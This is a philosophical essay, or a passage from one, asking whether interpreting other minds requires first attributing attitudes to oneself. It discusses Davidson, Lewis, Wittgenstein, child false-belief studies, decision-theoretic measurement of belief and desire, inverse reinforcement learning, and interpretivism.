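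McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, takes this idea further by comparing everyday psychology to chess. A novice learns to make moves that other players can follow, and the players correct one another, so each can often see directly what the other is trying to do. McGeer thinks we likewise learn to shape our beliefs, desires and actions by shared norms, and do not simply detect states that were already there. If the interpreter says she believes it will rain and then hangs her washing outside, her friends may ask her to explain herself. She can remove the mismatch between her words and her actions by taking back what she said or bringing in the washing, without having to detect a hidden state.

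Many beliefs are already settled, though. Someone who remembers that her umbrella is in the hall isn't making up her mind about it. Peters suggests that in these cases the step from "p" to "I believe that p" might develop from questioning other people. Children learn that they can find out what someone else believes by asking her whether p, because her answer usually expresses her belief. They then ask themselves the same question, and eventually they can move from the answer to "I believe that p" without inferring anything. This method begins with other people, which reverses the order in premise (1). Carruthers might reply that the last step still involves unconscious interpretation of inner speech. Peters would then be wrong about how we come to know our beliefs, but the interpreter would still have a starting point.

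### Speakers and their own words

Davidson looks for the source of authority in the difference between speaking and interpreting. His sample sentence is "Wagner died happy". Applied to Karl, the argument runs as follows:

1. Karl says "Es regnet". He and the interpreter both know that he holds this sentence true.
2. They also both know that he knows what he means by it.
3. Anyone who knows that he holds it true, and knows what he means by it, knows what he believes.
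4. So Karl knows what he believes. The interpreter may not, because she may not know what he means.
5. We must presume that step 2 is right, because interpretation depends on the presumption that speakers generally know what they mean.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Davidson imagines two people with no common language, alone together and trying to communicate. The best the speaker can do is to apply a limited stock of sounds consistently to things he thinks his hearer can notice. The hearer can use only this pattern and the surrounding events to interpret him. She can't interpret him at all without a pattern, but if there is one, his words generally mean what he intends, and it makes no sense to wonder whether he is getting most of them wrong. She has to work from clues and may always have misread them. Karl can't interpret his own words in the same way. If asked when "Es regnet"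 is true, he can't improve on saying, in German, that it is true if and only if it is raining.

Speakers still make mistakes. Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* discusses people who say things like "We need a few laughs to break up the monogamy." Such a speaker is wrong about a word's dictionary meaning, but he knows what he is trying to say, and his hearer understands him easily. A speaker can also fail to give his hearer enough clues to what he means, and Davidson says we may then conclude that he doesn't know what his words mean. But a speaker who always failed in this way would not be speaking a language.

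A defender of premise (2) can object that step 1 assumes Karl knows he holds the sentence true, which is itself an attitude. Davidson makes this assumption openly, for speaker and interpreter alike, so as not to build the asymmetry in from the start. So he explains at most how Karl knows *what* he believes, given that Karl already knows he believes whatever the sentence says. A second problem is that someone who speaks no German could be confident that the German statement is true, simply because the same words appear on both sides. Karl's knowledge of what he means must therefore consist in more than his ability to produce that statement.

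Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, sets out two further criticisms from Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig's 2005 book on Davidson. The first is that interpreters having to assume something doesn't explain why it is true. The second is that Karl has authority about many thoughts he never puts into words, which an argument about speech doesn't obviously cover. Gross is willing to grant that Davidson's explanation fails. For the regress, that would leave open how Karl knows his own mind, but it wouldn't show that he has to interpret himself.

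### Does interpretation conflict with first-person authority?

Lepore and Ludwig also argued that first-person authority conflicts with Davidson's whole account of interpretation. On that account, the evidence available to a radical interpreter settles everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes. Concepts such as *belief* and *meaning* exist to make sense of that evidence and have no content beyond that role.

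Lepore and Ludwig's first argument is also a kind of regress. To interpret Karl, the interpreter has to know that he is speaking and that it is raining. They argue that she knows this partly because she knows what her perceptual experiences represent, so she has already applied psychological concepts to herself. If she had to justify applying them by observing her own behaviour, she would need further experiences to observe it, and she would have to know about those too. So she must be able to apply psychological concepts to herself before she interprets anyone, and the content of those concepts can't lie wholly in making sense of behaviour.

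Gross replies that this confuses what the evidence is with how the interpreter came to have it. The evidence concerns rain and utterances, not anybody's attitudes. Whether it suffices for interpreting Karl doesn't depend on how the interpreter got it. She could have been born with it or been given it by a god.

This defends Davidson, but the threat remains for someone who has to interpret Karl without divine help. If every observation required her to know about her own experiences, a version of premise (1) would be true of her. A better reply, which Gross mentions but doesn't pursue, is that a belief about the rain may rest on the experience of seeing it and not on a belief about that experience. Davidson holds a view of this kind. He says that to perceive that it is snowing is, in the right circumstances, for the falling snow to cause you to believe that it is snowing. Sensations play a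 part in this, but they are not evidence for the belief. So when the interpreter looks out of the window, she need not attribute to herself the experiences she has.

Lepore and Ludwig's second argument appeals to Karl's point of view. We think of a rational agent as knowing his own mind without inferring it from his behaviour. Suppose two interpretations of Karl fit all the interpreter's evidence equally well. She must then allow that one is right and the other wrong, since Karl might know which is right. Davidson denies this because he thinks there is nothing further for anyone to know in such a case.

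Gross answers with an example adapted from Davidson. A speaker calls something "green" when the interpreter expected her to call it "blue". Perhaps she means green and is mistaken about the colour, or perhaps her word also covers bluish shades and she is right. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer, "By 'green' I mean green", contains the word in question, so the interpreter can accept it as true on either interpretation. Davidson can therefore grant the speaker authority without giving the interpreter any evidence for choosing between the two. Lepore and Ludwig may still feel that the speaker knows something her words fail to convey, but that assumes Davidson is wrong. Gross thinks psycholinguistics and neuroscience pose a more serious challenge, since they may uncover facts about meaning that neither the interpreter nor the speaker can readily observe.

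### Where interpretation has to stop

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argues that not all understanding can be interpretation. He imagines a pupil who has learnt to add 2 repeatedly. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, but then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. He may have understood the instruction as "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, and so on". His teacher can explain the instruction with another sentence, but he can misunderstand that one too. If he needed an interpretation to understand every rule, he would need another to understand that interpretation. Wittgenstein concludes in section 201 that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show this grasp by what they do in actual cases.

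The same reasoning applies to a theory of what Karl means. The interpreter writes down that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. This is useful to her only if she understands "it is raining". If she could understand her own sentences only by interpreting them, she would need a second sentence to give the meaning of the first, a third to give the meaning of the second, and so on. So she has to understand some sentence simply by being able to use it, for example by saying it when it rains and reaching for an umbrella when she accepts it.

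Davidson's theory allows for this. Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, quotes Davidson's claim that "All understanding of the speech of another involves radical interpretation", which covers only the speech of *another*. But Davidson can't simply borrow Wittgenstein's explanation, because he doesn't think speaking a language is a matter of following shared rules. He appeals instead to *triangulation*, in which two people respond to the same object and to each other's responses. For instance, a parent and child both look at a dog, and each notices how the other reacts. Smith objects that this leaves out what the situation is like for the child, and he adds the parent and child's shared experience of attending to the dog.

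Smith's own view shows that someone could accept a claim close to premise (1), applied to meaning, without reaching a regress. He thinks that I understand your words by taking them to mean what I would mean by them, and that this relies on my knowing what I mean. But he denies that interpreting myself is how I learn what I mean. On his view, I learnt to mean *dog* by "dog" when an adult and I were attending to dogs together, without first having to attribute a meaning to anybody.

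Wittgenstein's argument shows only that the interpreter can *use* a sentence without interpreting it. It doesn't explain first-person authority, because someone could fully understand "it is raining" and have no opinion about what she believes.

### What children get wrong

Carruthers argued that the main theories differ over the order in which children learn to attribute attitudes to themselves and to others. If children apply a single theory of mind to everyone, they should make the same mistakes about themselves as about other people, and stop making them at the same time. Goldman's account implies that they should be right about themselves first. Gordon's implies that they should be right about others first, because a child needs one simulation inside another to understand that her own belief may be false, and this should be harder than simulating another person.

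The usual test uses a Smarties tube, which children expect to contain sweets. An adult opens it to reveal pencils, closes it, and asks the child what she thought was inside when she first saw it. Around 70 per cent of three-year-olds answer "Pencils". The adult can also ask what someone who hasn't looked inside will think is there. In early studies, Josef Perner and colleagues (1987) found that children did better on the question about themselves, whereas Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington (1988) found the opposite.

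In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julian Watson published a meta-analysis of 178 studies of false belief. They found no significant difference between children's answers about themselves and about others, and both improved with age in the same way. The gap between the two may have changed with age, but the effect was small and fell just short of statistical significance. The results supported the theory-theory, and many psychologists took them as evidence against versions of simulation theory that give priority to self-knowledge.

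Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, followed up this hint with more data. The first analysis covered 244 groups of children from 91 papers, some of whom had answered only one of the two questions. The second used the 37 papers in which the same children had answered both, and the third used more than 1,200 children tested in a single laboratory. In all three analyses, three-year-olds did better on the question about themselves, while older children did better on the question about someone else.

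None of the three theories straightforwardly predicts this crossover. The younger children fit Goldman's prediction and the older ones fit Gordon's. The effect is also small. In Sobel's first analysis, the model explained only about one percentage point more of the variation when it allowed for the crossover. So the two abilities still develop roughly together, which favours the theory-theory, though less clearly than the evidence seemed to in 2001.

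The test may not measure exactly what the theories are about. Bogdan, in *Why Self-Ascriptions Are Difficult and Develop Late*, points out that a child can remember the content of an earlier thought (Smarties) without remembering that she *believed* it. Three-year-olds might answer the question about themselves correctly this way. He thinks self-understanding develops later because children can see where another person is looking but can't see themselves in the same way. Sobel, however, cites a 2017 study by Paul Harris and colleagues in which two- and three-year-olds were more likely to say "I don't know" than to point out that someone else didn't know something. That suggests some early awareness of their own ignorance, unless they say "I don't know" just to avoid a question.

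The ages are uncertain as well. Bloom and German (2000) quote the once common view that children can't attribute beliefs to themselves or anyone else until they are about four. But according to *False-belief understanding in infants* (Baillargeon, Scott and He, 2010), tests that rely on spontaneous responses suggest that children in their second year can attribute false beliefs to others. If so, three-year-olds may fail with the Smarties tube because they find it difficult to answer a direct question. The spontaneous-response tests don't compare infants' understanding of others with their understanding of themselves, so they don't show which comes first.

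The Smarties question also does not bear directly on Goldman's claim that people can introspect their *present* states. The question concerns a past belief that the child now knows to be false, and she could answer wrongly because of poor memory even if her introspection worked well. The data therefore give moderate support to the theory-theory's account of how children learn about false belief, and much weaker support to any account of how adults know what they currently believe.

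### Being wrong about oneself

People misjudge their own attitudes often enough that it matters when an interpreter relies on hers to understand others. Suppose she thinks she hates rain but actually enjoys it. If she projects her supposed hatred onto Karl, who also enjoys rain, she will wrongly conclude that he hates it. Her mistake may seem to show that she should have checked her opinion of herself first, and that the check would need checking too.

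But she made the mistake in one step, and she would have needed no more steps to get it right. A faulty thermometer still gives a reading without a second thermometer. There is a regress only if she could not have *formed* the judgement without an earlier one of the same kind, and the judgement's being false doesn't show that. She can also discover her mistake without starting from another self-attribution. She might see Karl smiling as he gets soaked, or a friend might remark that she always seems cheerful on wet days.

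Her justification is harder to establish. Davidson holds that, in general, believing that you have a thought is enough to justify that belief, although other evidence can overturn it. Someone who rejects this might insist that she show that her self-attributions are reliable before she relies on any of them. She couldn't do that without relying on some of her judgements, but she also can't test her eyesight without looking at things or trusting what others tell her. A person who makes this demand can't confine it to self-knowledge, because it would equally prevent her from knowing that Karl is holding an umbrella.

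## Methods that do not start from the interpreter's own case

An interpreter who distrusts everything she thinks about her own mind could still try to interpret Karl from what he does, what he can see, and how people in general behave. If she succeeds, premise (1) of the regress objection is false, because she has attributed attitudes to him without first attributing any to herself. She may still depend on her own mind in a weaker way if she has to use her own concepts or idea of what is reasonable to draw conclusions from this evidence.

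In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) states the restriction explicitly when he sets out Lewis's problem. The interpreter may use any physical fact about Karl, but no facts about anyone's mental states, "including our own".

### Lewis's six constraints

The interpreter has little evidence, so she needs principles that connect physical facts with mental ones. Lewis found them in our "general theory of persons", the common-sense platitudes about how people's beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another, to what they perceive and to what they do. In 1974 he drew six constraints from this theory, and two of them mention "us".

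| Constraint | What a good interpretation of Karl must do | Does it mention "us"? |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Represent him as believing and desiring what he ought to | Yes, because we judge what he ought to believe and desire |
| Rationalization | Give him beliefs and desires that are good reasons for his behaviour | No |
| Truthfulness | Represent him and the people he talks to as trying to speak truly and expecting it of each other | No |
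| Generativity | Derive the meanings of his sentences from a finite and fairly simple set of rules | No |
| Manifestation | Make what he is disposed to say normally express what he believes | No |
| Triangle | Give him the same attitudes whether we state them in his language or in ours | Yes, because we state them in our language |

Lewis used "behaviour" to mean bare movement. The movement of Karl's fingers along certain paths is behaviour in this sense, but his signing a cheque is not, because signing depends on what he intends. Lewis preferred to begin with Rationalization and Charity, treating Karl's speech as just more movement to explain. Once the interpreter has worked out Karl's beliefs and desires, she can use Truthfulness and Generativity to work out what his sentences mean, and then the Triangle principle to determine how he would express his attitudes himself.

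The Triangle principle's reference to our language is harmless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an English and an Italian interpreter who attribute the same belief to Karl, that snow is white, each in their own language. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* explains that for Lewis, the contents we assign to beliefs work like the numbers we assign to temperatures, as a way of keeping track of states and what they cause. An interpreter can therefore report Karl's beliefs in her own language without first working out what she herself believes, just as a nurse can report a patient's temperature in Celsius without taking her own.

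Charity is harder to separate from the interpreter. In Lewis's view, Karl ought to believe roughly what we believe, or what we would have believed in his place. Lewis imagined the objection that this is only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" The reply works if the interpreter merely *uses* her opinion. She has to rely on her own judgement about what Karl ought to believe, but she can do so without attributing that judgement to herself.

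Lewis's improved version of Charity seems to require more. On this version, some single way of reasoning must lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to his. Some single set of basic values must also account for our desires, given our beliefs, and for Karl's desires, given his beliefs. To check this literally, the interpreter would need a list of her own beliefs and desires, which she can't start with under Elliott's restriction. She could hardly draw up the list by applying Charity to herself, since she would be comparing her beliefs with themselves. But she can do without it if she reasons from Karl's evidence as well as she can and attributes the conclusion to him. This procedure fits better with a later formulation of Lewis's, quoted by Elliott, on which she should give Karl "attitudes that we would deem reasonable" for someone with his history.

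The interpreter must still find out what Karl's evidence is. Lewis's physical facts include the light that Karl absorbs, but not what he takes himself to have seen. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, point out that to apply Charity she would have to know the content of his evidence and how likely he thought various things beforehand. She can't assume she knows either at the outset. They conclude that she has to rely on Rationalization at first.

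### General principles and a cubic brick

Lewis was asking what makes an interpretation correct, and used his all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the question. Theory-theorists think that ordinary people apply something like his general theory, mostly without being able to state it. Carruthers lists some of the connections it would have to cover, such as those between where a person is looking, what he notices, what he sees and what he comes to believe. An interpreter can use these to reason that Karl is facing the window, so he sees the rain, and so he believes that it is raining. Another principle, about inference, is that someone who believes that all Fs are Gs, and learns that some object is an F, will come to believe that it is a G.

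These principles apply whatever F and G stand for, so the interpreter can't work out from them alone what would surprise Karl as he walked round a brick he believed was cubic. She also has to know something about cubes. Carruthers borrows the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's idea that having a concept partly consists in having certain expectations. Someone who has the concept of a cube, for example, expects a cubic brick to go on looking cubic from other angles in normal conditions.

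Carruthers concedes that the interpreter gets these expectations from her own grasp of *cubic*, by reasoning from the thought about the brick herself to see what follows. He finds it "immensely implausible" that she has learnt a theory with an entry for every concept, and nobody could have been born with the entries for *horse* or *car*.

Even with this concession to the regress objection, the interpreter can use her grasp of the concept without attributing it to herself. She can reason that the brick is cubic, so it will look square from over there, and then complete her prediction about Karl with the general principle that people are surprised when things don't look as they expected. Her premises are about a brick and people in general. Carruthers describes her as finding out what she would be disposed to think, which may suggest that she observes her own disposition and then transfers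 it to Karl, but she could equally well make the prediction without doing so.

The interpreter can be wrong about what Karl believes if his concept differs from hers. He may apply "cubic" to anything with at least one square face, and so not be surprised when he walks round and sees an oblong side. She will discover her mistake by watching him, and examining herself beforehand would not have prevented it.

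A defender of the regress objection might ask where the interpreter got the general principles. If she learned them by observing her own mind, she relied on self-attribution at an earlier stage. Carruthers, who thinks the core of the theory is innate, argues that children could not have built it from data as scientists do. The data would be descriptions of what people are doing, which already presuppose some psychology. Children would also have to notice that their previous theory was false, and he thinks they lack the concept of false belief until about age four. The infant studies that Baillargeon and her colleagues reviewed make that age doubtful. The argument about data doesn't depend on age, but it may show only that children need *some* psychology to begin with, which could be much less than Carruthers's core.

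### Ramsey's bets

The interpreter couldn't separate Karl's belief about rain from his dislike of getting wet just by watching him take an umbrella. In *Truth and Probability* (1931), Frank Ramsey showed how to separate a person's beliefs from their desires using their preferences among bets.

Suppose Karl prefers a hot dinner (A) to a cold sandwich (B). He would eat either indoors, so the weather wouldn't affect how much he enjoyed it.

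1. *Find a proposition with probability 1/2.* It must be neutral, meaning that Karl doesn't care for its own sake whether it is true. Let it be that a certain coin lands heads. The interpreter offers him a choice between "A if heads, B if tails" and "B if heads, A if tails", and he doesn't mind which he gets. If he thought heads more likely than tails, he would choose the bet that pays the dinner on heads. So he gives heads a probability of 1/2.
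2. *Set up a scale.* Let A be worth 1 and B be worth 0. These numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 on a thermometer. "A if heads, B if tails" is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If Karl likes a bowl of soup exactly as much as this bet, the soup is worth 0.5.
3. *Find the point midway between the soup and the dinner.* "A if heads, soup if tails" is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. If he likes a slice of pie exactly as much as this bet, the pie is worth 0.75.
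4. *Measure a belief.* The interpreter offers "A if it rains, B if it doesn't". If *r* is Karl's probability of rain, the bet is worth *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 0, which is simply *r*. He turns out to be indifferent between this bet and the pie. So his probability of rain is 0.75.

If Karl takes the umbrella while giving rain a probability of 0.75, the interpreter can infer that he thinks a soaking is more than a third worse than the nuisance of carrying it, because 0.75 × *L* has to be greater than *c*.

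The four steps do not mention the interpreter's attitudes, but they depend on many assumptions about Karl. One is that he is rational in a particular way, valuing each bet at the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that he also enjoys gambling, so that any bet is worth an extra 0.1 to him. The soup that he likes as much as the first bet is really worth 0.6, and the pie is worth 0.9. He will be indifferent between the pie and the bet on rain when his probability of rain is 0.8, but the interpreter will record that probability as 0.75.

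She also assumes that Karl sees the options as she describes them. If he thinks the cook will give him the dinner whatever the weather, his choices won't reveal what he thinks about rain. If he takes "if it rains" to mean "if the street is wet", she will measure the wrong belief. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report that Davidson rejected Ramsey's method for this reason. The interpreter has to put the bets into words that Karl understands, and a radical interpreter doesn't yet know what his words mean.

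Davidson still wanted to extend this kind of measurement to meaning, so he turned to a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which needs no bets. Jeffrey considered only which propositions a person would prefer to be true. Davidson replaced the propositions with sentences that the interpreter doesn't yet understand. She first uses the pattern of Karl's preferences among these sentences to identify his expression for "not both", from which she can define "and", "or" and "not". She then uses his preferences among simple and compound sentences to work out how strongly he believes each one. She applies charity only after that, looking for meanings that make most of the sentences he holds true come out true.

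Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find the start of this procedure puzzling. If Karl picks one sentence over another, the interpreter has to know whether he picked it because he wants it to be true or because he thinks it already is.

### One set of preferences, two sets of beliefs

Even if the interpreter gets past that point, Jeffrey's theory may leave her with several incompatible accounts of what Karl believes. If learning nothing new is assigned a desirability of zero, Karl's preferences fix the product of a proposition's probability and its desirability, but generally not each factor separately. The numbers below give an example.

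| | Probability | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation: his garden recovers | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| First interpretation: his train is on time | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second interpretation: his garden recovers | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Second interpretation: his train is on time | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The interpreter can get the second interpretation from the first by multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + *u*/2, where *u* is its desirability, and dividing its desirability by the same amount. All of Karl's preferences stay the same. (The method works as long as nothing he considers has a desirability of −2 or less.) But he thinks the punctual train more likely than the garden's recovery on the first interpretation and less likely on the second. If he holds true whatever he thinks more likely than not, he holds neither sentence true on the first interpretation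 and both true on the second, so Davidson's interpreter would be applying charity to different data.

According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, every existing repair faces another problem. They describe a trilemma in which a decision theory either leaves beliefs underdetermined, makes demands that no ordinary person meets, or relies on facts that the interpreter can't discover from physical information alone.

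The statistician Leonard Savage got a unique set of probabilities by assuming that people have preferences among all possible ways of assigning outcomes to circumstances. Some of these assignments are impossible to arrange. For example, Karl would need an opinion about an act that has exactly the same result whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Richard Bradley added preferences between conditionals. Someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef, but no choice of meals would reveal that preference. James Joyce added facts about which of two propositions a person finds more likely, but these are among the facts the interpreter was trying to discover.

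Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about which of the two Karl thinks more likely. Someone who denies this can treat both interpretations as correct, so the trilemma is less serious for her. The trilemma also doesn't undermine the claim that the interpreter can proceed without self-attribution, because none of the missing information is about the interpreter.

### Running a planner backwards

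Cognitive scientists usually aim for less than certainty. In inverse planning, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe it, the interpreter applies Bayes' theorem to a model of planning to work back from an action to its goal.

Simulation left it open whether Karl took the umbrella to stay dry or to return it to a friend. Suppose the interpreter begins with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for these goals. At a corner, Karl turns towards his friend's house and away from his office. She estimates the probability of that turn at 0.2 if he only wants to stay dry and 0.9 if he is returning the umbrella. Multiplying these by the initial probabilities gives 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for staying dry and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for returning the umbrella. The second figure is 60 per cent of the total, so she now thinks it somewhat more likely that he is returning it.

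The interpreter can get the initial probabilities from what she knows about other people, without considering why she herself carries an umbrella. The other figures come from her model of planning, and most such models assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

Computer scientists have a related method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, a program receives numerical rewards and learns to behave in ways that earn more of them. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and looks for rewards that would make it a good strategy. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for this in 2000, they noted that a reward of zero for every outcome is always a solution, but a useless one, because no behaviour is then better than any other and whatever Karl does is optimal. They therefore added conditions, such as preferring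 rewards that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

These methods need some assumption about how well Karl pursues his goals. In their 2018 paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann consider an interpreter who has to discover that as well. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns goals into behaviour. They show that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

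Suppose Karl takes his umbrella on 88 per cent of rainy mornings. A standard formula gives the chance of his taking it as 1/(1 + e^(−*bd*)). Here *d* is how much more he would like the result of taking it than the result of leaving it, and *b* is how strongly his choices follow his desires. At least three readings fit:

- *Karl is fairly rational and wants to be dry.* Let *d* be 1 and *b* be 2. The formula gives 0.88.
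- *Karl is perversely irrational and wants to be wet.* Now *d* is −1, because he would prefer the result of leaving the umbrella, and *b* is −2, because he tends to choose what he likes less. The two minus signs cancel, so the formula again gives 0.88.
- *Karl acts by reflex.* Rain makes him reach for the umbrella 88 per cent of the time, and he has no goals at all.

Further rainy mornings won't help, since all three readings lead to the same predictions.

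A preference for simple explanations does not exclude the last two readings, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a reading's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. No reading can be much shorter than the shortest program for Karl's behaviour, because running the planner and goals it specifies reproduces that behaviour. The reflex reading is barely longer than this minimum, as it consists of that program and an empty list of goals. The perverse reading needs only two more minus signs than the rational one. The reading that most people would call correct may well be longer than the reflex reading, because it has to specify separately what Karl wants and where he goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an interpreter has to add assumptions about what people want or how they reason, which she can't get from behaviour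 and simplicity alone.

### Ruling out the odd readings

Lewis's interpreter also knows what happens inside Karl. If she found a mechanism in his brain that kept track of the weather and compared the likely results of different actions, she would have good reason to reject the reflex reading. The perverse reading is harder to exclude this way, because she could label the same state of the mechanism either as a desire to be dry or as a desire to be wet that works backwards.

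The Rationalization principle determines which label to use. In Lewis's view, our common theory of persons defines desire partly by what it leads people to do, so a state that regularly makes people keep dry is a poor candidate for the desire to be wet. Lewis's comparison with a defective calculator allows exceptions. Karl could act contrary to his desires about rain, but people in general could not.

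In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott makes a similar point about the demand for rationality. Lewis took decision theory to describe an ideal that people only roughly approach, and thought that common sense credits them with no more than "a modicum of rationality". So the fact that ordinary people fail to meet the exact requirements of a decision theory would not be an objection to his constraints.

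Elliott agrees with the critics, however, that choices don't determine beliefs and desires, and argues that Lewis never thought they did. He gives a numerical example of the kind of underdetermination Lewis had in mind. Three possibilities differ only over something that Karl will never observe or affect, such as whether a distant star has one, two or three planets. On one interpretation, Karl gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 (the remaining 0.4 goes to other possibilities) and values them at 3, 6 and 9. On another, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and the values are 7, 7 and 5. The average value, weighted by probability, is 7 both times. Since nothing Karl sees or does ever separates the three possibilities, he would behave the same way on either interpretation.

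Lewis's remedy was to prefer the more reasonable interpretation. The second interpretation makes Karl certain, without evidence, that the star doesn't have three planets, which seems a good reason to reject that interpretation. Elliott acknowledges that Lewis said little about what such considerations were and gave little argument that they would rule out enough interpretations. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that Charity can rule out enough of them either, since the interpreter would already have to know how Karl understood his evidence and what he believed before he received it.

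The remedy brings back the interpreter's own standards. When she rejects the perverse second interpretation, she relies on her view that certainty without evidence is unreasonable. An interpreter with a different view of evidence might keep that interpretation. Lewis could reply that the theory of persons is shared, so neither interpreter is entitled to a private version. But each must use her own judgement to apply it. The methods that mention only Karl therefore avoid self-attribution more completely than they avoid relying on the interpreter, who still uses her own concepts to predict his surprise at the brick.

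Ludwig thinks the dependence goes deeper. Replying to two commentators on his work with Lepore, he argues that the third-person point of view presupposes a first-person one. Karl, for example, says "Es regnet" while it is raining, the street is wet and clouds cover the sun. The interpreter must decide which of these conditions to match with his sentence. She distinguishes meaning one from meaning another, so she thinks some answers must be wrong. Davidson could say that the answers differ only as ways of keeping track of Karl, much as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are ways of recording the same temperature. Ludwig answers that she would then have to regard Karl's language as poorer than hers, though it may be just as rich. So in interpreting him she must respect the distinctions she draws in her own case.

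This is a good reason to think that the interpreter can't interpret Karl without relying on her own language, but she can rely on it just by using it. She distinguishes rain from a wet street by noticing that a street can be wet under a clear sky. To notice this, she has to think about streets, but she needn't judge what she means by "street".

Ludwig suggests that interpreters could narrow down possible interpretations by assuming that speakers are like us in certain psychological respects. This assumption mentions us, so an interpreter who had to defend it might need to say what we are like. She could replace it with claims about human beings, for example that they are more likely to remark on the rain than on the shine it leaves on the pavement. She can check such claims by listening to other people. The claims may seem obvious to her because they are true of her, but she can rely on them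 without knowing that.

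## Whether the interpreter needs an interpreter

An interpreter who reasons from what Karl does, and from how people generally behave, need not attribute any attitudes to herself, but she still has some. This hardly matters if Karl's beliefs exist independently of her interpretation. But it matters a good deal on *interpretivism*, the view that a suitably placed interpreter's attributions fix what a target believes. If Karl's beliefs depend on hers, then hers would seem to depend on the beliefs of someone who interprets her.

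### Belief on both sides

Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism* (1998), finds interpretivism in both Davidson and Daniel Dennett, and states it as an equivalence. A person believes that *p* if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information, if there were one, would attribute that belief to them. The interpreter is an idealised human being. Her information can't include what the person believes, because that would make the equivalence trivial. Interpretivists think we can know the equivalence *a priori*, that is, without observation. A person can believe that it is raining even if nobody actually interprets them, as long as the ideal interpreter would judge that they do.

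Byrne compares this with an account of moral goodness on which a state of affairs is good if and only if an ideally impartial observer would judge it good. The concept of goodness appears on both sides, but the right-hand side states a psychological fact about the observer, not a moral fact. In the account of belief, both sides state facts about belief, because attributing a belief to Karl means having a belief about him.

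The equivalence is therefore useless as a definition, because someone who didn't know what "believes" means would have to learn the word before she could understand the right-hand side. But this circularity is harmless if the interpretivist claims only that the two sides always go together. For example, Ann is Ben's sibling if and only if Ben is Ann's sibling. We know this a priori, and we can work out either fact from the other, though nobody could learn what a sibling is from this equivalence.

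Interpretivism can still be informative if it claims only this equivalence. Byrne points out that the ideal interpreter would surely not interpret two people differently unless they or their surroundings differed physically. If the equivalence holds, no two people can differ in their beliefs without such a physical difference. This conclusion doesn't require reducing beliefs to anything physical.

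The circle does harm when someone offers the equivalence as an account of what believing *is*. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, calls this stronger view constitutive interpretationism. It holds that Karl's believing that it is raining consists in his being interpretable as believing it. If being interpretable is a matter of what an ideal interpreter would believe, a regress of facts follows:

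1. Karl's belief consists in the fact that an ideal interpreter would believe that he has it.
2. Her belief about Karl would consist in the fact that a second ideal interpreter would believe that she has it.
3. The second interpreter's belief would consist in a fact about a third, and so on.

This argument is a reconstruction. If the first interpreter's belief depended on how Karl would interpret her, the series would form a circle, this time a circle of facts. In *Interpretation*, Kriegel (2010) presents what he calls a "regress-or-circularity argument" against the view that to have an intentional property is just to be best interpreted as having it. An *intentional* property, in this sense, is one of being about something, as Karl's belief is about the rain.

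The problem with this regress is that each belief is explained by another belief, but nothing explains why there are any beliefs at all. The interpreters can't run out of time, as a person making one attribution after another would, because the steps are not acts that anyone performs. An interpretivist could accept the missing explanation if she took other people's beliefs for granted and wanted only to explain Karl's, but not if she wanted to explain how there can be minds in a physical world.

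Byrne concludes that interpretivists should not present their view as an account of what constitutes belief. He also doubts that the equivalence is true. Suppose you are walking alone in a forest and see a rabbit in some tall grass. You think "Lo, a rabbit", give no sign of having seen it, and soon forget it. You believed that there was a rabbit, but an interpreter who knew only how you behaved would not attribute this belief to you. She would have to know what you would have done in other circumstances, for instance that you would have mentioned the rabbit if you had met a hunter. Byrne objects that neither ordinary people nor anthropologists know many such facts, so an interpreter who did would no longer be an idealised version of either. An interpretivist may reply that idealising someone means giving her knowledge that real people lack. But the more facts she needs about what you would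 have done, the more it looks as if those facts, rather than her interpretation, settle what you believe.

### Martian puppeteers

Byrne also considers a regress in the interpreter's evidence. It comes from an example by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer stores what a typical person would do in any circumstances and moves the body accordingly. Peacocke thinks the body has no attitudes, however normal its behaviour.

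Suppose he is right because thinking Martians are pulling Karl's strings. To interpret Karl, the interpreter must know whether he has thinking puppeteers. She can't start with this information, since it concerns someone's attitudes. If she has to find it out, she may discover that the Martians look like puppets of the Venusians, and the Venusians like puppets of the Plutonians. She can't reach a final opinion about any of them until she has settled whether the next puppeteers think.

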